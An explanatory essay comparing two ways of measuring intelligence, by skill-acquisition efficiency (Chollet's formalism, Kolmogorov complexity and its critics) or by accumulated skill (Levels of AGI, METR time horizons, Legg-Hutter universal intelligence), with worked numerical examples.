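# Measuring intelligence by learning efficiency or by accumulated skill

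## Skill, learning and what a test score can show

A test of ability can be designed to measure either accumulated skill or skill-acquisition efficiency. Accumulated skill is what a person or system can do when tested, however the skill was acquired. Skill-acquisition efficiency, or learning ability in everyday terms, is how much new skill a learner gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A chess master who stopped improving years ago has more accumulated skill than a child who went from knowing only the rules to a good club standard in one winter, but the child probably learns faster.

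Psychologists have argued about the distinction for a century, because schools and employers want to know both what candidates can do now and how they will develop. It has become pressing for artificial intelligence because developers can produce skill by training systems on a scale that no person could match. A high score may then be weak evidence of how a system would handle unfamiliar tasks.

### Achievement tests and aptitude tests

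An achievement test records what someone has learned, as a driving test or a geometry exam does. An aptitude test is used to predict what someone will learn, such as how well an applicant would do in a course she has not begun. In the early days of testing, many people assumed that achievement tests measured the effects of learning, while aptitude and intelligence tests measured an inborn capacity independent of learning. *Aptitude and Achievement Tests*, by the psychologist Anne Anastasi (1984), traces what became of that assumption.

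Anastasi's history starts with the achievement quotient, an index from the 1920s. A child's educational age was the age at which the average child earned the same score on a school achievement test, and mental age was the equivalent for an intelligence test. Dividing educational age by mental age was supposed to compare what the child had learned with what the child could learn. The result was expressed as a percentage, so a pupil with an educational age of nine and a mental age of ten scored 90 and was labeled an underachiever. Pupils who scored above 100 seemed to be performing beyond their own capacity. Anastasi explained that these results arise because no two tests correlate perfectly, so predicting one score from another will overestimate some pupils' scores and underestimate others'. This happens just as much when an achievement test is used to predict an intelligence test score. By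 the middle of the century, the index had disappeared from the major textbooks.

The deeper problem was that the two kinds of test overlapped heavily. In 1927 Truman Kelley estimated from their correlations that the overlap between widely used intelligence tests and achievement batteries was about 90%. Anastasi concluded that both kinds measure "developed ability" and lie along a continuum. Tests at the two ends differ in how precisely the test maker can specify the experience behind the answers. A test in solid geometry presupposes a course in solid geometry, whereas the Stanford-Binet intelligence test presupposes little more than growing up in twentieth-century America. They also differ in how people use the scores. A licensing exam is used to determine whether someone is competent now, while a typical aptitude test is used to estimate how much and how fast someone will learn from a particular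 course or apprenticeship. Yet in Anastasi's words, "all tests actually assess current status", and a score does not explain why a person performs at that level. Explaining it requires knowing something about the person's past experience.

The Carnegie Foundation's *Aptitude, Ability, and Achievement* (2007) reports that two educational researchers, William Cooley and Paul Lohnes, mixed items from a mental ability test with items from an achievement test and challenged readers to sort them, which is virtually impossible. This seems to suggest that aptitude is only a name for a way of using scores, but the essay holds that aptitude is real, since denying it would mean denying Mozart and the prodigies of chess and mathematics. This is fair, but people recognise a prodigy by more than skill. An observer hears a child play well and knows that the child is six years old and so cannot have practised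 for long. Inferring unusual learning ability requires knowing both the accumulated skill and the short time spent practising, and a test paper shows only the skill.

Skill in one subject often makes the next subject learnable. A good arithmetic test predicts performance in an algebra class, and the educational psychologist Robert Ebel, whom Anastasi cites, even argued that aptitude for learning consists mainly of relevant knowledge. If he was right, a learner's priors (whatever the learner brings to a task before practising it, built in or learned earlier) are a large part of what makes people quick or slow to learn, and not just a nuisance to subtract.

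### Two learners and one test

A single test score does not show how fast a learner is improving. For example, learner A scores 60 on a test today and gains 1 point a month, while learner B scores 40 and gains 4 points a month. If the gains hold steady, A still leads by 63 to 52 after three months. The two are level after about 6.7 months (60 + t = 40 + 4t, so t = 20/3), and after a year B leads by 88 to 72.

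Anyone choosing between them on today's scores of 60 and 40 would pick A. That would be the right choice for a job that ends within six months, but probably the wrong one for a job that lasts years. The scores don't show how fast each is improving. To estimate that, an examiner needs at least two measurements at different times.

Two measurements may not be enough either, because scores are noisy. Suppose each score has a typical error of 3 points. The difference between two scores then has a typical error of about 4.2 points (3 times the square root of 2), so B's gain of 4 over one month could easily be luck. Over six months, B gains 24 points and A gains 6, which is a much clearer difference. The test may also have a maximum score. If the maximum is 100, B reaches it after 15 months, and the test can't measure anything B learns after that.

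Even with a well-measured slope, an examiner who wants to compare skill-acquisition efficiency also has to know, or hold equal, the practice and the priors. B may practise four hours for every hour that A does, in which case they gain the same amount per hour of practice. Or B may have studied a neighbouring subject before and be drawing on that knowledge.

A single test can show who learned faster, though, if both people started at the same level and had the same lessons. If A and B both started from zero 20 months ago, their scores of 60 and 40 imply average gains of 3 and 2 points a month. This is one proposed reason why ability tests work as well as they do among people with similar schooling, whose accumulated skill roughly reflects how fast they have learned. The inference fails when experience differs widely, and past speed may not carry over to the next subject.

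### Correlation and predictive validity

How well a test predicts is an empirical question, usually answered with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures go together across a group. At 1, a plot of one measure against the other forms a rising straight line, so either measure determines the other exactly. At 0, a straight-line forecast based on one measure doesn't help predict the other. A negative correlation means that high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other.

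Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and a later outcome, such as grades, job ratings or published research. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the test accounts for, so a validity of 0.3 corresponds to 9%. Validity can also be expressed as the chance that, of two candidates picked at random, the one with the higher test score also has the better outcome. If both measures follow a bell curve, that chance is about 60% at a validity of 0.3 and about 67% at 0.5, compared with 50% for a test with no predictive value. These odds are useful to an admissions office with thousands of applicants, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one applicant.

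A test's predictive validity depends on the group tested, the outcome predicted and the time between the two. In the example of A and B, today's test ranks them correctly for an outcome three months away but incorrectly for one a year away. A correlation between scores and later success also doesn't show why the test predicts success. High scorers may learn faster, they may already know things that the later work requires, or whatever gave them their early advantages may continue to help them.

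### How a language model comes by its skill

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have numerical strengths called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using selected examples and rewards for good answers. They then release the model for people to use.

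The weights normally stay fixed during that use, mainly because of catastrophic forgetting. New training changes the same numbers that hold the old knowledge, and can erase much of it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to store an AI system's experience, adds that repeated retraining takes a great deal of computation and that developers have no reliable way to undo a bad update. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, warns that malicious users could teach bad behaviour to a model that updated on every conversation. Developers do revise the weights between releases, in rounds of extra training.

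The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment of November 2026 in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own. Its best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The evidence comes from one family of models, smaller versions failed to improve themselves this way, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

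A model with fixed weights can still improve at a task by using material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. A user who puts a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task into the input will often get a better answer to the next case. Developers showed this on a broad scale in 2020 with GPT-3. The improvement lasts only as long as the material stays in the input. The input has a limited size, and models tend to use long inputs less well than short ones.

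Continual learning is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without the loss of what the learner knew before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test built from chains of professional assignments, puts it in a formula. A learner has weights θ and a stored state s, and an update rule U combines them with new experience e:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ_old, s_old, e)

Classical research on neural networks focused on changing the parameters θ. In today's models, θ usually stays fixed and only the stored state s changes. This state is kept in the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its input and stores its notes. A system can improve this way for months, for example by recording why a tool call failed and reading the note before the next attempt.

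Whether notes count as learning depends partly on how the word is defined. Transformer reserves the term for changes to the weights and likens a model with a database to the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who tattoos reminders on his skin. *Continual Learning Exam* counts both weight changes and notes. The survey on memory counts stored experience only when it improves later actions, so recall alone is not enough. That criterion is demanding, but it seems to me more useful than the other two.

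Most tests of AI systems cannot measure such improvement. These snapshot tests score a model once, on separate tasks, with no chance for experience on earlier tasks to help on later ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine version of the two-learner problem, in which a strong system may score high without learning anything while a weaker one improves but still scores lower. The paper's solution is to run the same system on the same tasks twice, once with its earlier experience and once without, and to count the difference in score as the gain. A system that scores 70 both times has a gain of zero, while one that scores 40 without its experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15. Because each system is compared with itself, differences in starting skill and task difficulty largely cancel out.

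### Testing for research capability

The choice of measure matters most in research, where people take the test at the start of their training and models take it at the end. Applicants to American graduate schools have long taken the Graduate Record Examinations, whose general part was called the Aptitude Test until October 1982, when the board renamed it to avoid misunderstandings about its purpose. These applicants have years of research training ahead, so the score has to serve as a forecast of how they will do after it, and how fast they learn matters a great deal.

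A language model is tested after most of its training is over, and its weights will not improve until the next release. Measuring accumulated skill therefore makes sense, because that skill is most of what the model will bring to the work. Research also depends on learning, since it consists largely of finding out what nobody knew beforehand, and scientists carry lessons from one project into the next. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, note that most evaluations of automated research start the system afresh for every problem, so they cannot detect learning that carries over between problems. Test scores may also have limited predictive validity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

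One view is that learning is the better guide to a system's capability in research, because research keeps presenting unfamiliar problems. The AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, takes this view. Another view is that skill is the better guide, because it shows whether a system can do the work, however much training it needed. A third is that a model with fixed weights still learns within a session, from its input and its notes, and that any fair measure has to count this learning too.

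## The case for measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, bases much of his argument for measuring learning on chess. He recalls that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of human reasoning. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computing pioneer, listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things it involves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, largely by searching through possible moves. Building it taught its makers little about human thought, and neither the program nor their knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games.

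A person playing chess uses the abilities on Newell's list. Nobody is born knowing chess or predisposed to it in particular, so a strong player must have learned it with general abilities, and could have used them to learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person, but it is poor evidence in a program because programmers can build in the skill without the abilities.

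Chollet argues that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet largely agrees with those critics, because he thinks the researchers did the thinking and the program is the result.

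### How developers buy skill

Chollet's word for what developers do is that they "buy" skill, and they can pay in priors or in training data.

A program can get its skill from priors, meaning that a person solves the problem and writes the solution into the program. In the 1960s the programmer T. G. Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests. The program could do nothing else, because Evans had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles himself. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

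It is harder to spot when developers have raised a system's skill by supplying more data, because a system that trains on examples does learn in some sense. His example is a lookup table that stores situations together with the right action for each, and treats a new situation like the nearest one in the table. If developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, they can make the system play well by filling the table densely enough. Each entry adds to its skill, but how far it can generalize from a stored case to a new one depends on the rule for matching cases, which more entries do not improve.

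OpenAI Five, a prominent AI system at the time, played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably defeated it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet thought that deep learning systems of that period resembled the lookup table. He allowed that later methods might generalise better, but insisted that high scores would not be enough to show it.

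Chollet still regards task performance as a perfectly good measure when people want the system to do only the specified task. It is a bad measure when they want the system to cope with situations its makers did not plan for, as is normal in research. To test for that, an examiner needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the developers may have done the hard part beforehand, as Evans did. Chollet calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalization.

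### Learners and the programs they produce

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks, after accounting for its priors, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has practised. To make this definition precise, he separates the thing that learns from the thing that performs the tasks.

In his formalism, a task has four parts: an internal state, a function that generates situations, a function that scores responses and returns feedback, and a rule that updates the state after each response. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation. An intelligent system has three parts: an internal state, a function that generates skill programs, and a rule that updates the state based on feedback. A skill program takes a situation and returns a response, and may have its own working memory. If a developer uses a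 training algorithm to produce a neural network that plays one game, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

The training phase consists of repeated rounds. In each round, the task generates a situation. Without seeing the situation, the system generates a skill program to respond to it. The scoring function returns a score and some feedback, which may be full, partial or blank. The system and the task then update their states. Chollet calls the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum.

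When training ends, the system generates one last skill program, which then runs without the system on a separate series of evaluation situations. The system receives no further information, so it cannot learn from these situations. Skill is the average total score the program would earn over all possible runs of the evaluation. Someone must also set a threshold, θ, for each task, and a program solves the task if its skill exceeds that threshold.

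So skill belongs to the program, and intelligence belongs to whatever wrote the program. Chollet warns against picturing the evaluation phase as a child sitting a school exam. The child goes on adapting during the exam, and in his terms the exam would be part of training, with blank feedback. (Whether a language model with fixed weights is a skill program or a learner is a separate dispute.)

### Difficulty, priors and experience in bits

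Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience using algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity H(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s on a fixed universal computer. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because probably no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. The relative complexity H(s₁ | s₂) is the length of the shortest program that prints s₁ when given s₂ as input. It is near zero if s₂ contains nearly all the information in s₁, and about as large as H(s₁) if s₂ is irrelevant.

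Programs are strings too, so the same measure shows how closely two programs are related. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold θ in the evaluation phase. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the situations in the curriculum. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Suppose Sol takes 1,000 bits to write down, and someone who already has TrainSol needs another 600 bits to turn it into Sol. The difficulty is 0.6. If TrainSol passes the evaluation as it stands, the difficulty is zero and the task requires no generalization. (Chollet's wording describes GD as the share of the solution that the training solution explains. The formula gives the share left unexplained, which is what the rest of his argument needs.)

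The simplest program that fits the training cases can be a bad guide to new ones. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. A learner is given two points, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true, and the shortest rule that fits is "true if x is above zero". The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A program that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, since −0.1 lies 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one, but that program is longer. On this view, a program that is ready for an uncertain future has to contain more information than one that only compresses the past.

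This first version of GD does not take account of what the developers built in. The developer-aware version adds the system in its initial state, IS₀, to the free input:

GD(IS) = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

If the developers have already put the answer into the system, this falls to about zero. The system's priors are the share of the solution that it held before training:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

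If the initial system shortens the remaining description from 1,000 bits to 800, P is 0.2. Only relevant information counts, so facts about botany give a system almost no priors for chess.

For experience, Chollet takes each training step t and asks how much the new data could have reduced the system's uncertainty about the solution:

E_t = H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)

Total experience E is the sum of these amounts over the curriculum, divided by H(Sol). Noise adds nothing to E, and neither does repeating what the system has already learned. A slow learner may need to see the same fact many times, and each exposure counts until it has learned the fact. If a fast learner learns all it needs in ten steps and a slow one takes a hundred, the fast learner's E stops growing after ten.

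### The formula and a worked case

The definition of intelligence puts these pieces together:

I(IS, scope) = Avg over T in scope of { ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C [ P_C · GD(IS, T, C) / ( P(IS, T) + E(IS, T, C) ) ] }

For each task T, the sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the threshold θ_T. P_C is the probability of that curriculum, while P alone stands for the priors. The weight ω_T is the value the examiner places on solving the task. The formula then averages the results over the scope, which is the range of tasks considered. Chollet's second version replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach. In both versions, each task contributes skill times difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

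Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) write in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* that if two agents learn a new task to the same proficiency, the more intelligent is the one that needed less experience, knowledge and built-in advantage. Their example is sign language, which chimpanzees can learn, but much more slowly than people.

For a case with numbers, take two learners that reach the same skill on the same task. The difficulty is 0.6 for both, and both start with priors of 0.2. The fast learner needs experience of 0.2 and the slow one needs 0.8. Leaving out the weights, the fast learner scores

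0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

and the slow one scores

0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6

The two learners would score the same on a test given only at the end, but under the formula, one is two and a half times as intelligent as the other.

The example simplifies the formula by using one task instead of averaging over many, and by assuming that each learner succeeds every time. If the fast learner reached the threshold in only 40% of its possible curricula, its score would drop to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the two would tie. The example also sets generalization difficulty (GD) at 0.6 for both learners, but GD depends on the curriculum. A learner that works through more varied situations will often have a TrainSol closer to the final solution, which lowers its GD and hence its score.

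The values for priors and experience also can't be chosen freely. A learner that ends up with Sol itself must have got all 1,000 bits of it from its priors and experience, so the two must add up to roughly 1 or more. The fast learner's total is 0.4, so it must have passed by luck or with some other program, which Chollet's definitions permit.

### Nobody can compute it

H, the complexity of a string, is uncomputable, so no program can calculate it for every string. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a mathematical treatment of machine learning, concludes that H has little practical use because it cannot be used to predict how hard something will be to learn or to measure how well a learner has learned it.

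Gurevich (2024) argues in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue between a logician and his former student, that H, the length of a string's shortest description, cannot be computed even to within a fixed margin. Suppose some computable function always came within N of H. Subtracting N would give a computable lower bound on H, and this bound would grow without limit because H does. A short program could then search for the first string whose bound exceeds some enormous number and print it. That program would be a short description of the string, which contradicts the bound.

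Gurevich also objects that GD depends on the choice of programming language. Switching from one universal language to another changes H by at most a constant, which Chollet treats as harmless. But GD is a ratio, and adding a constant to both its numerator and denominator can change it greatly. Gurevich imagines a task where the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, which gives a difficulty of 0.01 and means the task involves hardly any generalization. In a language where every complexity is a million higher, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1 and close to the maximum.

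Chollet could reply that researchers can agree on a single language with as little built into it as possible, and Gurevich's logician grants that this works in principle. The problem also shrinks as programs get longer. If the numerator were 10 million and the denominator a billion, adding a million to each would raise the difficulty only from 0.010 to 0.011. The objection is most damaging for tasks with short solutions, such as small puzzles.

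Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends a different definition against the objection that complexity is uncomputable, and the same defence would work here. He treats complexity as the verdict of an ideal judge with unlimited computing power, whom real judges approximate. This makes the concept legitimate but does not provide a way to measure it. Anyone who finds a shorter program for a string lowers the estimate of its complexity, but cannot in general know how much further the estimate might fall. One cannot even tell whether a ratio of two such estimates is too high or too low.

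Chollet asked only for a computable approximation, and said the framework's main value was in changing how people think about evaluation. His practical advice for comparing two systems does not use H. The examiner picks tasks that both systems can learn, sets a skill level that both can reach, ensures they start with similar priors, and sees which one reaches that level with less experience. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle tests that grew out of the paper, uses this informal version. It names prior knowledge and experience as the two resources a learner uses, and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

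Gurevich takes a similar position. His logician says that the approach does not really rest on algorithmic information theory, though the theory can inspire it. This seems right, because the argument that developers can buy skill never depended on H and so holds even though H fails as a measure.

The formula was supposed to put priors and experience on one scale, so that an examiner could compare a system that starts with a lot of knowledge against one that starts with very little. Without it, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and says that a test built on innate human knowledge should not be used for AI systems that start with more. Taken literally, that excludes all language models pre-trained on billions of examples, which are the systems most people now want to assess.

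### Choosing the tasks and their values

The examiner chooses the weights ω_T and the scope, and these choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose X scores 1.5 on puzzles and 0.4 on languages, while Y scores 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights of 0.5, X leads by 0.95 to 0.85. If the examiner doubles the weight on languages, Y leads by 1.3 to 1.15.

Chollet included this subjectivity deliberately. He argues that no learner is intelligent about everything, and he cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner does better than chance only by making assumptions that suit the problems it meets, and human assumptions suit the human world. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than someone who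 always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore rejects attempts to rank all intelligence on one absolute scale, such as the one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and uses human tasks as the frame of reference.

That is a reasonable defence of having a scope, but it does not help anyone choose between two scopes. A laboratory that chose the tasks after seeing the results could get nearly any ranking it liked. An examiner can guard against this by publishing a general description of the tasks and their weights beforehand, while keeping the tasks themselves secret.

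The threshold θ is a similar choice. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes one student who learns quickly at first but slows down near mastery, and another who starts slowly but is faster by then. Chen argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's definition does not, because it adds up the experience needed to reach the threshold, whatever the shape of the learning curve. But its ranking of the two students can change with the threshold. If the first student reaches 80% after 10 hours and 95% after 60, and the second takes 20 and 40 hours, the first is more intelligent by this measure at 80% and the second at 95%. A test with a low threshold could therefore pick the wrong learner for research, which demands a high level of skill.

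### Knowledge and ways of learning

The hardest objection to Chollet's view may concern how he divides human priors, and he half concedes it in a footnote. He distinguishes three kinds. The first is reflexes, which he sets aside as too specific to matter. The second is knowledge about the world. Here he relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that people are born with basic expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. The third is priors about how to learn, such as the assumption that events have causes. He says an examiner should control for knowledge, since it gives a learner a head start, but not for priors about how to learn, because they are the intelligence the examiner wants to measure.

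Chollet admits in the footnote that the boundary between the two is fluid, since knowledge also helps people to acquire skills. For example, the human ability to find one's way around in two dimensions could be called knowledge about space or a specialised way of learning about places, and Chollet accepts either description. But an examiner should subtract the ability from the score if it is called knowledge, and count it towards the score if it is called a way of learning. Ebel, who thought aptitude was mostly relevant knowledge, would have denied that there was a boundary.

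The formula does not resolve this. Its measure of priors, P, covers everything in the initial system that shortens the description of the solution, including the learning procedure. A system might therefore be penalized for having a better learning procedure. The penalty is probably small when the procedure is very general, because such a procedure contains little information about any one solution. It could be large for a procedure that suits one family of tasks, which is how Chollet describes human learning.

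Chen objects that many studies find children to be better learners than adults, so Chollet's definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. A defender can answer that some kinds of learning do get slower with age, and that adults make up for it with accumulated skill. But that skill includes better ways of studying a new subject, which lower an adult's score if they count as knowledge and raise it if they count as learning ability.

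### Whether it is intelligence

Gurevich finds it hard to dispute that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but he doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. He asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010, about Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet wanted a definition that would point researchers towards flexible systems, and had said he was not trying to give the one true definition. That answers the objection that "intelligence" means more than this, but it doesn't answer Valiant's question, because a definition meant to guide research still has to correspond to something real.

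Some of Chen's other objections are mistaken. He says that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time and so would score far higher than people. But memorising involves almost no generalization difficulty, so it would add almost nothing to a score under the formula. He also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, although Chollet himself objects to unlimited data. The objection about computing power is fairer, because the formula counts only information. A system that used enormous computing power to learn from three examples would score higher than one that learned from four on a laptop. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but leaves them out because he thought information efficiency was the most useful guide for research at the time.

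*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares rival definitions of AGI by how well each could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. Chollet's approach gets high marks for being testable, requiring breadth and having a clear standard of comparison, but only partial marks on whether a system must set its own goals and whether results stay comparable as the tests change. These are one author's ratings, which nobody has yet checked independently, and the high mark for testability applies to Chollet's puzzles, not his formula.

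According to Aguilera Briones, the approach's greatest strength is that it targets a failure that top scores can hide, since success on familiar tasks does not show that a system can handle an unfamiliar kind. The sharpest criticism is that the puzzles may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and easy for people, so failing them points to a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds this answer reasonable, and it is a reasonable account of failure. It is less helpful for interpreting success, because a system might pass by a shortcut that no person would use, as Deep Blue did at chess. Chollet acknowledged this risk, writing that his hopes for the puzzles were highly speculative and that nobody had yet established how well scores on them predict performance at anything else.

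Aguilera Briones also presents the objection that the standard is too strict. If a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it seems perverse to withhold the title because the system is slow to learn contrived puzzles. Someone who objects this way can accept everything Chollet says about how the system acquired its skill. An employer who needs work done may not care what it took to acquire that skill.

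## The case for measuring what a system can already do

Other people besides employers care more about a skill than about how someone acquired it. For example, a patient wants a surgeon who can do the operation well, and hardly cares whether the surgeon needed five years of practice or fifteen.

Risk assessors have a similar reason to measure skill. If a model can break into a power company's network, the company is in the same danger whether the model learned from a thousand examples or a trillion. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines several dangerous kinds of AI by what they can do. A "pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and a "cyberwarfare AI" can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Either might be built before a system as versatile as a person, so an assessor who waited for signs of general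 learning ability could miss both.

The amount of training needed also matters less for a model than for a person. Every new doctor has to go through medical school, but developers can train a model once and then copy it. Suppose a person needs 10,000 hours of practice to learn a trade and a model needs the equivalent of 10 million. The model is a thousand times less efficient, but if a million people use it, the practice comes to 10 hours per user. This argument works best for skills that many people want. If a laboratory needs someone to run an instrument that exists nowhere else, the training would serve only that laboratory.

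Research seems like a hard case for this view because researchers keep learning throughout their careers. But if two biologists know the same things and do equally good experiments, a department has no reason to prefer the faster learner for a project that uses what they both know, even if the other needed ten times as much study. The slower learner may fall behind when a project requires a technique that is new to both. How much this disadvantage matters depends on how often such projects arise, and an examiner who cares only about performance can measure it by including them in the test.

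People with broad skills need to learn new ones less often. A biologist who already knows statistics, programming and chemistry has fewer techniques left to learn, and will probably learn the next one faster because it resembles something she knows. If Ebel was right that aptitude for learning consists mainly of relevant knowledge, a test of broad skill also measures much of a person's ability to learn.

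### Capabilities and processes

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, defined AI as the science of getting machines to do things that people would need intelligence to do. Deep Blue was a success by this definition, because people need intelligence to play chess that well. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) quotes Minsky and points out that he leaves open what intelligence is. That may be an advantage, because people can agree that a machine has proved a theorem even if they disagree about whether it thinks.

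Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) adopts the principle of judging systems by their capabilities, not by the processes that produce them. According to Aguilera Briones, the framework separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. The paper placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". It described the "Competent AGI" level as closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and said that no public system had reached it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the framework because it was still unclear how far AI systems were from matching human cognitive abilities.

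Whether AGI has arrived can depend on how it is defined. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim, while definitions based on skill acquisition or on a profile of human abilities did not.

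### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known performance measures, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs a model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of half an hour and a 50% horizon of two hours. The measure does not account for how much training the model needed.

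The results depend on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR introduced new tasks and new software for running them (METR, 2026). Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes, which implies an earlier estimate of about 138 minutes (214/1.55). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though none of the models had changed. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

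METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models have therefore reached the top of the test's range, as learner B did on the 100-point test after 15 months.

### Averaging over all tasks

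Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should estimate a model's expected performance over the whole range of tasks it might meet:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[ f_M(t) ]

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. Using the formula doesn't require assuming that a fixed list of tasks can stand for all the others, or that a hidden property called intelligence explains the scores. In the paper's example, engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The one who optimises only for handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo.

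They add that an average can mislead, since one model may fail on trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only on the hardest. They therefore propose a second number for generality, which is high when a model's successes are concentrated among the easier tasks. But under their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond it gets about a third of the generality score of a model that stops at difficulty 2, even though it solves every task the other does and more. The generality score seems useful only for comparing models of similar overall capability.

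Legg and Hutter had already proposed a much broader average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from definitions by psychologists and distil them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

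Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

E is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment in bits, which Chollet writes as H. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

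Legg and Hutter had to weight the environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would accept that answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt it is that hospitals and chemistry laboratories are complicated, so they count for almost nothing in the sum.

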